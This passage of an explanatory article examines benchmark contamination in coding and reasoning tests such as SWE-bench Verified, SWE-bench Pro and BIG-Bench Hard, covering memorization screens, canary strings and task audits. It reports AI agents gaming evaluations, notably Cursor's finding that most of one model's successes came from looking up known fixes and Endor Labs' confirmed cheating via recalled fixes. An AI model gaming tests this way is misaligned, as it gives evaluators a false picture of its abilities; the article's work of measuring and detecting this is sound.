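The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. The model quoted four lines of code and the comment above them from the astronomy library Astropy. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the project before the fix, and every agent attempting the task can read them. Opus could have learned them from any copy of Astropy that predates the fix. OpenAI also does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model showed strong signs of remembering, so the probing shows that all three models had some exposure but not how much.

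OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, until better tests were ready. The technology site The Decoder saw a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores. But Latent Space's hosts pointed out that OpenAI's own models did not lead on SWE-bench Pro. Whatever OpenAI's motive, anyone can check the Pylint and SymPy examples against the public code.

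### Scores above the apparent ceiling

The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the test, so if they were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Later models have scored well above that. The results below come from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, last updated on 1 September 2026, and all use the same simple harness. The last column is calculated from the scores. For example, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 problems, so even if all 15 were flawed, it must have solved the other 67 flawed ones.

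| Model | Score | Problems failed | Flawed problems solved, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 15 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 18 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 19 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 25 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 57 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 87 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 121 | 0 |

The zeros mean only that the score alone implies nothing. GPT-5.2 did solve some problems that OpenAI thought nearly impossible.

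Memorization is an obvious explanation for the high scores. A model trained on Pylint's later code can add its `get_annotation` function even though the issue doesn't ask for it. Solutions have also had more time to enter training data. Anthropic gives May 2026 as Claude Opus 5's knowledge cutoff, 21 months after the release of Verified. The model's training data could include OpenAI's article about the audit, which prints several gold patches.

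But the arithmetic does not prove that the models remembered the answers. OpenAI described the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable. A better agent might infer a function's name from the conventions of the surrounding code, or repair related bugs that an overly wide test also checks. Some of the reviewers' objections may also have been too strict. An agent could also look up the existing fix during the test unless the evaluator prevents it, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation does by blocking network access and deleting the project's later history.

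Claude Opus 5 failed 15 problems in total, so it solved at least 34 of the 49 with narrow tests, or 69%. That seems high if the model was guessing details that the issue leaves out, though some tests may check a predictable name and others an arbitrary one. A model that passes a test by producing an exact and unpredictable message has probably seen it before. An evaluator would have to go through the 49 problems one by one to tell the predictable details from the arbitrary ones.

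Results by difficulty are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 38% of the 42 tasks that the 2024 reviewers estimated would take one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved all 42, but only about 95% of the 261 tasks estimated to take 15 minutes to an hour. If estimated difficulty no longer predicts failure, the remaining failures may come mostly from faulty tests. Either a large improvement in real skill or memorizing the fixes would produce this pattern.

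The order of the leading models means little. At a score of 97%, the standard error on 500 problems is about 0.8 points, and only 0.8 points separate first place from third. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and therefore no longer runs it on new models.

### The reply from a co-creator

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, also called Verified saturated, but saw less reason to abandon it. In a Hacker News discussion, Press put the saturation point at 93.9%, the score Anthropic had reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and argued that any model below it still had room to improve. Latent Space had reported in February that SWE-bench's creators expected a ceiling between 87% and 95%. Six models on the Vals AI leaderboard have since passed 95%. Either fewer problems are impossible than the creators assumed, or models are solving some of them using information that the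 tasks do not provide.

As another participant in the discussion objected, saturation is only part of OpenAI's complaint. A weak model could raise its score by memorizing fixes long before it reached the ceiling. A third participant sensibly suggested trusting only large differences in score. A model that scores 90% is almost certainly better than one that scores 40%, but a lead of 93% over 90% could come from memorization.

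Press (2026) also rejected the general argument that SWE-bench is invalid because its source material is public. In a June post on X, Press pointed out that scores were close to 0% at first, which would be surprising if models had memorized the answers. This is a fair point about the earliest models, since the fixes were already on GitHub and having them in the training data evidently did not help those models much.

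It is much weaker as a defence of recent scores. Early harnesses were crude, and a model that cannot operate its tools will fail even if it has memorised the fix. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of tasks, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. Copies and discussions of the tasks also multiplied as the benchmark became popular, giving newer models more chances to train on them.

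### Anthropic's memorization screens

Anthropic tried to measure how much memorization contributed to its own results. In its April 2026 system card, it reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified, compared with 80.8% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It had filtered its training data but still found signs of memorization. In one task, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then finished with a patch containing the same helper functions as the gold patch.

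To screen for such cases, a Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the solution came from memory. It looks for evidence such as a distinctive comment or identical code where other solutions were possible, and it discounts similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program looks for comments copied from the gold patch. If either check flags an attempt by any model being compared, Anthropic removes the problem for all of them and recomputes their scores.

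Suppose model A solves 470 of the 500 problems (94.0%) and model B solves 404 (80.8%). The screen removes 60 problems, of which A solved 56 and B solved 36. On the remaining 440, A solves 414 (94.1%) and B solves 368 (83.6%). A's score hardly changes, but its lead shrinks from 13.2 points to 10.5 because B did badly on the removed problems.

The real results follow a similar pattern. Anthropic tried every cut-off for the probability, since no single value is clearly right. At its reference value of 0.7, the screen removed 8 to 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench versions, including Verified. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points, which left at least 9.6 points of its 13.1-point lead on Verified. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement, and said the model had also improved on internal tests that were never in any training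 data.

This is good evidence that Mythos Preview is better at programming than Opus 4.6, but weaker evidence that 93.9% is the right score. Both models may have benefited from exposure that the screen missed, and comparing them would not reveal it. OpenAI's clean-subset comparison for GPT-3 had the same weakness.

The screen is also poorly suited to the problems in OpenAI's audit because it detects patches that resemble the gold patch. A model might remember only that Pylint's tests expect a function called `get_annotation` and write the rest itself. Remembering that name could decide whether the model passes, but the screen would find little to flag in the rest of the patch. Mythos Preview's score implies that it solved at least 51 of the 82 flawed problems. Rescoring it on the other 418 would be a useful additional check because it would exclude the problems where a remembered detail is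 most likely to matter.

Anthropic's own results give another reason to suspect memorization. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did worse on the flagged problems than on the rest, which suggests that the flagged problems were harder. Mythos Preview did about equally well on both groups. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder problems.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. Their system card refers back to the April screening and gives no new figures for how the scores change when flagged problems are removed. Vals AI also measured 95.0% for Fable 5, which confirms the score but doesn't show how the model achieved it.

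A different benchmark suggests that recall is still common in these newer models. The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that require secure code and confirmed cheating on 38 of them (19%), almost always because the model had reproduced a project's real fix from its training data. This happened even though the prompts had been tightened to discourage cheating, and Endor Labs concluded that no instruction can stop a model from drawing on a fix it has memorized. The 19% rate cannot be applied to SWE-bench Verified, because its tasks and checks are different.

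## BIG-Bench Hard and what held out means

A canary string could not protect SWE-bench, whose answers were already on GitHub, but BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models from 2022, includes one in its files. Google researchers later called its subset BIG-Bench Hard a "held-out" test. This was true for the models they were studying, but the term can mean several things.

### The 23 tasks

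BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark) has more than 200 tasks, contributed by Google, OpenAI and many other organisations. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues picked out the hard ones in 2022. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no scores from human raters. They also dropped tasks that did not use multiple choice or an exact match with the reference answer. Finally, they removed every task on which the best published model had beaten the average human rater, which left 23.

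About half of these are language tasks, such as spotting sarcasm. The other half are what *Watch Your Steps* (2024) calls algorithmic, meaning that simple rules and an algorithm can solve them. One algorithmic task is to keep track of objects that people swap. Here is an invented question of that kind:

> Ana has a red ball, Ben has a blue one and Carla has a green one. Ana and Ben swap balls. Then Ben and Carla swap balls. Which ball does Ben have now?

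The answer is the green one. Most tasks have 250 questions, but this task and one about putting objects in order have 750 each. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) counts 6,511 questions in total. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists seven tasks with only two possible answers, on which a model would score about 50% by guessing.

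The tasks were hard for 2022 models when they had to answer immediately. Suzgun and colleagues found that a later version of Codex beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks when it wrote out its reasoning first.

### Three meanings of "held out"

| Meaning | Who keeps the questions out, and of what | Does BIG-Bench Hard qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of fine-tuning | One developer, out of one model's fine-tuning data | Yes, for Google's Flan models |
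| Marked for exclusion | Any developer who filters for the canary string, out of all training data | The makers asked for this, but not every developer did it |
| Private | The test's owner, out of public view | No |

BIG-Bench Hard has always been public. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) uses questions and answers downloaded from the benchmark's GitHub page.

The Flan models are the clearest case of a test left out of fine-tuning. Google trained them by instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) describe the training data, which covers more than 1,800 tasks. They call BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU held-out because the data includes neither. To see which parts of the data mattered, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model on several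 variants of the data and on older collections. The table gives the resulting scores on BIG-Bench Hard with a few solved examples in the prompt.

| Fine-tuning data | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|
| Flan 2022 | 39.3% |
| Flan 2022 without examples of written-out reasoning | 30.0% |
| Flan 2022 without inverted tasks (the model gets an answer and writes the question) | 24.2% |
| P3++ | 30.8% |
| Flan 2021 | 28.3% |
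| Super-Natural Instructions | 15.6% |

The first three rows differ by up to 15 points, although all three variants left out BIG-Bench Hard. Better training on other tasks can therefore produce a large gain on the test, so such a gain is not in itself a sign of contamination.

"Held-out" here means only that the benchmark was excluded from fine-tuning. T5 dates from 2019, before BIG-bench existed, so its pretraining data could not have contained the benchmark's files. A developer who fine-tuned a 2024 base model on the Flan data could still call BIG-Bench Hard held-out in this sense, even if the base model's pretraining data included every question. The label also applies only to a particular model, since another developer could fine-tune on the same 6,511 questions.

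### How a canary string works

The BIG-bench canary is a random code of 32 hexadecimal digits. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ codes of that length, so nobody will write this one by accident. Every task file in the benchmark contains the code and a notice that the data should not appear in training corpora. Developers can search for the code and drop any document that contains it. Outsiders can ask a finished model for the code, and a model that gives it correctly must have trained on text that contained it.

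The filter works only on copies that still contain the canary, and people often convert benchmarks into other formats. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers BIG-bench tasks for download as records with fields for the question and the answers, but no field for a canary. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models* likewise converted all of BIG-Bench Hard into records with a prompt, an answer and a category. If someone posts records like these online, a search for the canary will miss them, as it will miss a blog post that discusses a single question.

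A model that reproduces the BIG-bench code may not have seen the benchmark. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post written after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, explains that other benchmarks have included the code in their own canaries and that writers have put it in blog posts about AI evaluation. The model may have learned it from one of those. Even a model trained on BIG-bench files may remember the code but none of the answers, because the code appears in hundreds of files and each answer appears in only one.

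A failure to reproduce the code is even weaker evidence. The developer may have removed the code and kept the questions, or the model may have seen the code too rarely to memorize it. The result also depends on the wording of the request. In one informal test, GPT-4o mini did not seem to recognise "BIG-BENCH" but did recognise "BIG-bench", and Llama 3.1 405B gave the correct code only at the third prompt. The tester had first tried Llama on Meta's chat site, where it looked up the answer on the web, so anyone running this test also has to make sure that the model cannot search.

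### Which models have seen BIG-bench

The best evidence is about GPT-4, because it comes from OpenAI's own search for contamination. OpenAI said in its 2023 technical report that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data, and it left the benchmark out of the published results. It did not say which tasks were affected.

*Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a blog post, quotes a later test by an outsider of GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before post-training. The model reproduced the canary and perfectly recalled long stretches of code for 4 of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tried. The recalled code, unlike the canary alone, shows that the model had memorized parts of the actual files. But none of the four tasks (a set of visual puzzles, simple arithmetic, a measure of social bias and a persuasion task) belongs to BIG-Bench Hard. The post concludes that models do well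 on benchmarks because they trained on the test data, but the quoted test did not measure any effect on scores, and remembering a task's code is different from remembering its answers.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the earlier models that can reproduce the canary string, and adds two from November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The two developers had different policies, so the result has different implications for each.

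Google employee Dave Orr confirmed that the company chose not to filter for canaries. It searches for the text of benchmark questions instead. The post's author considers this weaker, because Google can search only for benchmarks it has thought of and may miss discussions of a question or a model's attempts at it. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that the method is stronger, because it catches test questions on pages that have no canary, but would still prefer to use both. That seems right, since a canary can catch an obscure benchmark that is missing from Google's list. Given Google's policy, Gemini's knowledge of the canary string is unsurprising and is little evidence that it saw the answers.

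The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain. Anthropic's canary filter covered the BIG-bench code and in some cases removed whole collections of related documents, yet the model learned the code. Anthropic found that unusual formatting let some benchmark documents past its filters. A canary broken across two lines could escape an exact search in the same way, though this is only a guess. A developer's statement that it filtered for a canary therefore does not guarantee that the filter worked. Anthropic also suggests that people who publish a model's answers to a benchmark attach a canary to those answers.

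### How much of BIG-Bench Hard models can recite

A more direct test checks whether a model writes out the questions and answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applied the recitation test described earlier for HumanEval to BIG-Bench Hard, with the same four base models.

| Base model | BIG-Bench Hard recited | HumanEval recited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 2.0% | 96.3% |
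| Hy3-preview | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.7% | 73.8% |

Even these low figures may include some false matches. One BIG-Bench Hard task, which makes up 3.8% of the benchmark, consists of short logical expressions built from the words True, False, and, or, and not. A model that continues a list of such expressions could reproduce one from the benchmark by chance, along with the right answer. The figures may also miss some contamination, because the matching ignores paraphrases and a model may have learned from a question that it cannot recite. The results therefore show that these models did not memorize BIG-Bench Hard in the way that two of them memorized HumanEval, but they do not show that the benchmark was absent from their training data.

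### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

By early 2025, leading models had near-perfect scores on many BIG-Bench Hard tasks. That February, researchers at Google DeepMind released BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. The new tasks require, for example, longer chains of deduction or learning rules from examples in the prompt. The benchmark has 4,520 questions, with 200 for each task except one, which has 120. It addressed saturation, but it protected against contamination only briefly, because its questions are also public and later models can train on them.

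Its main score is a harmonic mean of the task accuracies, which punishes a model for failing at any one task. For n tasks with accuracies a₁ to aₙ, it is

H = n / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ)

A model with 80% on one task and 5% on another has an ordinary average of 42.5% but a harmonic mean of 9.4%. The benchmark adds a small correction to the formula to handle scores of zero. In the first results, the best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 44.8%, and the best general-purpose model reached 9.8%.

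The most recent scores here, from *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid* (2026), are for open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of responses in which the grading program could not find an answer.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Harmonic mean | No answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 20.2% | 5.3% | 49.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1% | 4.0% | 58.3% |
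| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 17.2% | 5.5% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9% | 3.1% | 42.9% |

The first three models have about the same ordinary accuracy. But GPT-OSS was right in about 46% of the responses where the program found an answer, compared with 21% for Llama 3.3. Its low score is therefore at least partly due to unfinished or badly formatted answers, though it is not necessarily the better reasoner, because the questions where the program found its answer may have been easier. None of these models is close to the frontier. The leading models of 2026 probably score far above o3-mini's 44.8%, and we can't tell from these results how much they could still improve on the test.

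Smaller models score very poorly. *ReSyn* (2026) found that an instruction-tuned model of about 7 billion parameters did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer for each task. Training on synthetic reasoning problems raised the model's accuracy by a relative 27% or so, but only to 14.3%.

### Use as a check on a coding score

Suppose a model scores 92% on HumanEval and 55% on BIG-Bench Hard. It may have memorized HumanEval, or its developer may have trained it mainly on code and neglected tasks such as detecting sarcasm and recommending films. A model that scores 92% on both may have real skill or may have seen both tests in training. Because the two tests measure different abilities, comparing their scores is not enough to tell whether a model is skilled or has seen the tests. Comparing HumanEval with BIG-Bench Extra Hard has the same problem. The mismatch is even greater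 for agent benchmarks, because a model can answer the questions in both BIG-Bench tests in a single response, without using tools or recovering from a failed command.

We also cannot infer a model's exposure to one test from its exposure to another. MiMo-V2.5 recited less than 1% of BIG-Bench Hard but almost three-quarters of HumanEval.

A comparison across many models is more useful. If most models that score about 55% on BIG-Bench Hard score 60 to 70% on HumanEval, one that scores 92% on HumanEval deserves a closer look. This works best for mid-sized models. The strongest models score near the maximum on both benchmarks. Small models' high HumanEval scores are among the most suspicious, but these models may do no better on BIG-Bench Extra Hard than if they always gave the same answer. An evaluator still needs to test an outlier on unseen programming problems to learn whether its coding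 score is inflated.

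## Keeping a test held out

Unseen programming problems can show whether a high HumanEval score reflects skill, but only while they stay out of training data. Test builders can keep the problems secret, take them from source code that was never public, use problems that appeared after a model's training ended, replace the problems regularly, or release them in a form that is hard to train on. These methods can be combined, but each leaves some way for the problems to get into training data.

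| Method | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private problems | Training on copies of the test files | Outsiders can't check the tasks or rerun the test | The answers may still be public, and each run shows the problems to the model's provider |
| Private source code | Training on the answers or finding them online | The owner has to buy or license code and usually can't share it | The set is small, and each run exposes some of the code |
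| Problems dated after training | Exposure in any training that ended earlier | Someone has to keep finding and checking new problems | The stated end of training may be wrong, and the answer may be online during the test |
| Regular replacement | Continued use of a set that has leaked | Evaluators have to rerun old models on each new set | Scores from different sets aren't directly comparable |
| Protected distribution | Accidental training on the plain text | Storage and special software | Someone recovers the text or reposts it |

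### The three parts of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended when it gave up SWE-bench Verified, uses the first two methods for parts of its test set. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released it in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects. The tasks work like those in SWE-bench Verified, but they require larger code changes, with reference solutions averaging 107 lines across four files. Human experts rewrote the task descriptions and added lists of requirements so that agents would know what the hidden tests check.

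| Part | Tasks | Source | What Scale keeps private | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Nothing | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | The tasks | None |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases from startups | The tasks and the code | Yes |

For the public and held-out parts, Deng and colleagues chose projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL. These licences let anyone use the code, but anyone who distributes software built from it must do so under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this requirement to deter companies from training commercial models on the code.

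But a licence does not stop the code from spreading. *AgentSeal*, an audit posted on the forum of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found text from the gold patches of 234 of the 731 public tasks (32%) in other repositories. For 148 tasks, the hidden test code was visible in the original pull request. A developer who excludes the 11 projects could still collect the copies in other repositories. The audit measured whether the text was publicly available, not whether any model had trained on it. It had no dates for the copies, so some may have appeared only after the benchmark did.

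Scale made the held-out part similar to the public one so that it could later check whether models had overfitted to the public tasks. The two parts have 731 and 858 tasks, so at scores near 60%, a gap of more than about 5 points would be unlikely to be chance. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a study that made this kind of comparison for GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, and found that accuracy on a private counterpart was up to 13% lower for some model families. But according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, results on the held-out part will not appear on the public leaderboards.

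Even if they did, they would not show whether a model had memorized the projects themselves. The 858 tasks come from public code, so their fixes are as available for training as those of the public tasks. Only in the commercial part are both the problems and the answers off the public web.

### Public and commercial scores

The table compares four models that Scale ran in the same harness on both parts. The public scores come from Scale's page. The commercial scores come from *SWE-bench Pro*, a page where Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, reproduces Scale's private leaderboard as of September 2026. The margins in the last column are calculated from Scale's 95% margins for each score.

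| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

Three of the four drops are too large to be chance, but they do not measure inflation, because startups' code may be harder to work with than established open-source projects. A difference in difficulty should affect all four models about equally, so GPT-5.4's larger drop is more interesting. It may have gained more from exposure to the public projects, or it may be worse at this kind of business software. Its drop exceeds Opus 4.6's by 10.9 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the true difference could also be close to zero.

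Some larger gaps between the two leaderboards are misleading. GPT-5's 27-point gap compares a public score of 41.8% at its high reasoning setting with a commercial score of 14.9%, which Deng and colleagues report for its medium setting. Scale Labs also reports an earlier public score of 23.1%, only 8 points above the commercial score. In the same early comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%, a drop within the margin of error.

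### The rise to 80.3% and OpenAI's audit

The best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026. Models improved over that time, but differences in how the test was run probably also contributed to the rise. GPT-5, which scored the 23.3%, later reached 41.8% on the same tasks. Scale's leaderboard includes both runs with a cost cap and a limit of 50 steps and runs with no cost cap and a limit of 250. Developers also use their own harnesses. Morph lists GPT-5.2 Codex at 56.4% in OpenAI's harness and 41.0% in Scale's.

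After the fast rise, OpenAI audited the tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the hidden tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one, AI agents inspected each project and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

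From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The two reviews sometimes disagreed about what was wrong with a task. They also covered only the tasks the filter had flagged, so they could not find faults in the other 445. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole public set, which found that 15 to 24% of the tasks could not be solved without guessing or remembering the original code. That range is lower than OpenAI's estimate partly because it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

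### How broken tasks lower or raise a score

A task lowers scores if its tests reject correct work. One SWE-bench Pro task asks for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test expects "Sample", but the instructions never mentioned removing ".app", so agents that followed them reported "Sample.app". After Dan, Da and colleagues (2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*) added that requirement to the instructions, five systems solved the task, which no system had solved before.

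Tests that accept incomplete work raise scores. Another SWE-bench Pro task asks for a cache, a store of recent results that saves a program from fetching them again. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes. Instructions that describe the reference solution file by file also make a task easier than intended.

Faulty tests can also reward memorization, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. The grading is right for 70, the tests check for an unstated detail in 20, and they accept incomplete fixes in 10. A model that can solve 60% of each kind passes 42 of the 70, none of the 20 and perhaps all of the 10, which would give it a score of 52%. An equally skilled model that remembers the unstated details would also pass 12 of the 20 and score 64%. Both models would score 60% if the tests were sound.

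This could explain part of the gap between SWE-bench Pro's public and commercial scores. If the commercial tasks have similar faults, a model has to guess the missing details in those tasks, but it may remember them for the public ones. The 80.3% score is also compatible with OpenAI's estimate. The leading model must have passed some of the broken tasks, as on SWE-bench Verified, through weak tests, good guesses, memory or an answer it found online.

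### Repairing the public tasks

Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale, repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642 in their revised set, SWE-Bench Pro V2. The table groups the 480 repaired or dropped tasks by their main fault.

| Fault | Tasks | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grading program or test environment faulty | 247 | Lowers |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 141 | Lowers |
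| Tests miss part of the requested change | 34 | Raises |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 22 | Raises |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the set, but not all of them necessarily produced wrong grades. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, such as a script that had run a whole project's tests instead of the relevant ones. Many of those 223 may have graded most solutions correctly before the change.

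Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours, or about two hours per task, repairing the 200 tasks that two AI-assisted audits had flagged. When they changed an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. The project kept the change only if the second engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%, so the set was already saturated when it appeared. At least one system solved each task, which is good evidence that none is impossible. V2 is therefore a fairer test than the original, but it is no better held out, because its projects and their fixes are older than the models tested, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions cannot prevent memorization during training.

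### Answer lookup

An agent that has never trained on a bug's fix may still find it during the test. This is answer lookup, taking an existing solution from files or the web instead of working one out. It affects any benchmark made from bugs that people have already fixed in public.

Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, measured the effect on SWE-bench Pro in 2026. An AI reviewer read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that 63% of the successful solutions had come from retrieving the known fix (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). Cursor then reran the test with the projects' later history removed and web access restricted. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

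Opus 4.8 lost only 14 points when Cursor closed off the sources, although about 55 points of its original score came from retrieved fixes. It could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without help. A model that looks up an answer may therefore still have the skill to solve the task, but looking up answers makes the original score useless as a measure of that skill.

The older Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by less than 1 point, and GPT models also generally showed smaller gaps than Opus 4.8. Cursor gives fuller figures for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages.

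| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Among these five models, Composer 2.5 ranks second with open access and last with restricted access, so answer lookup can change rankings as well as scores. A small part of the drops may come from losing documentation, which an agent without the web also can't reach. Jain also notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents looked for answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

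Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It competes with the companies whose models it tested, and the article promotes tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But the largest drop it reports on SWE-bench Pro is for Cursor's own model. Scale's repair work also supports the main finding. Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word on 351 tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of them once it could not reach GitHub. But the rate varies a lot between models. In a later trial with open access, only 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted a code-hosting site.

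Evaluators can prevent most answer lookup with the same restrictions that Cursor used. They can also have an AI model read the records of each run, as the US government's evaluation centre CAISI describes doing in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Some have abandoned the benchmark instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions.

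Programmers normally use the web, so a test that blocks access to it measures a somewhat artificial way of working. If the test uses private code, an evaluator can leave the web open, because the answers aren't online.

### Dated problems and regular replacement

A benchmark builder who wants to publish every task can use problems that did not exist when the model was trained, as LiveCodeBench did with programming contests. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench do the same with software repairs by continually collecting recent GitHub issues. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) notes that gathering tasks and making each project run took a great deal of manual work for the original SWE-bench, and that these newer benchmarks use software agents for that work.

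Collecting tasks automatically takes less work but also removes some of the human checking. Hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro had serious faults even after people had reviewed them, so automatically collected tasks probably have at least as many. Evaluators could keep only the clearest tasks, but this would leave fewer tasks and might favour easy ones.

The method also depends on knowing when training ended. A developer may give a date for pretraining and then post-train the model on newer material, or update the model without changing its name. A new problem can also closely resemble an old one. A recent bug usually has a public fix by the time it becomes a test task, because the fix supplies the hidden tests. An agent with web access could look up the fix even if it is too new to be in the training data.

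Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that new problems soon enter training data, and that replacing them makes it harder to follow progress over time. If one model scores 60% on the spring set and a newer one scores 66% on the autumn set, the newer model may be better or the autumn set may be easier. Running the older model on the autumn set would settle this. If it scores 54% there, the newer model leads by 12 points, not 6. But every model in the comparison then has to be rerun on each new set, and companies sometimes withdraw old models. A benchmark builder can reduce the problem by keeping a private group of tasks unchanged from one set to the next, although those tasks then need all the protection of a private test.

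### Releasing a test without its text

Protected distribution is meant to let anyone run a test without putting its text online. The simplest form is an encrypted file. Encryption keeps the text from web crawlers, but everyone who runs the test has to decrypt it, and one careless upload makes the text public.

In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a more ambitious form. They would publish the numbers that a language model computes while reading a question, instead of the question itself. Most language models use a design called the Transformer, which processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, and stores them so that it can refer back to them while it writes. This store is the KV cache. For a question of t tokens and a model with L layers, the published package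 would be

(K and V for tokens 1 to t at every layer, h, Y)

where h is the last token's vector at the second-to-last layer and Y is the correct answer in plain text. A model can start writing its answer from K, V and h. Pretraining, by contrast, needs the tokens themselves, because the model learns by predicting each one from those before it.

The package must make it impractical to recover the question, let the model answer about as well as it would from the text, and work for other models too. The last condition is difficult because each model has its own internal vectors. Al-Lawati and colleagues would compute the package with one widely used model and translate it mathematically for the others. They cite experiments in which researchers joined parts of different networks with little loss of performance, but the full scheme is still a proposal.

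It has several limits, some of which Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge:

- The cache is large. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 100,000 tokens take up 50 gigabytes, or about half a megabyte per token. Heavy compression could reduce the total to 350 megabytes.
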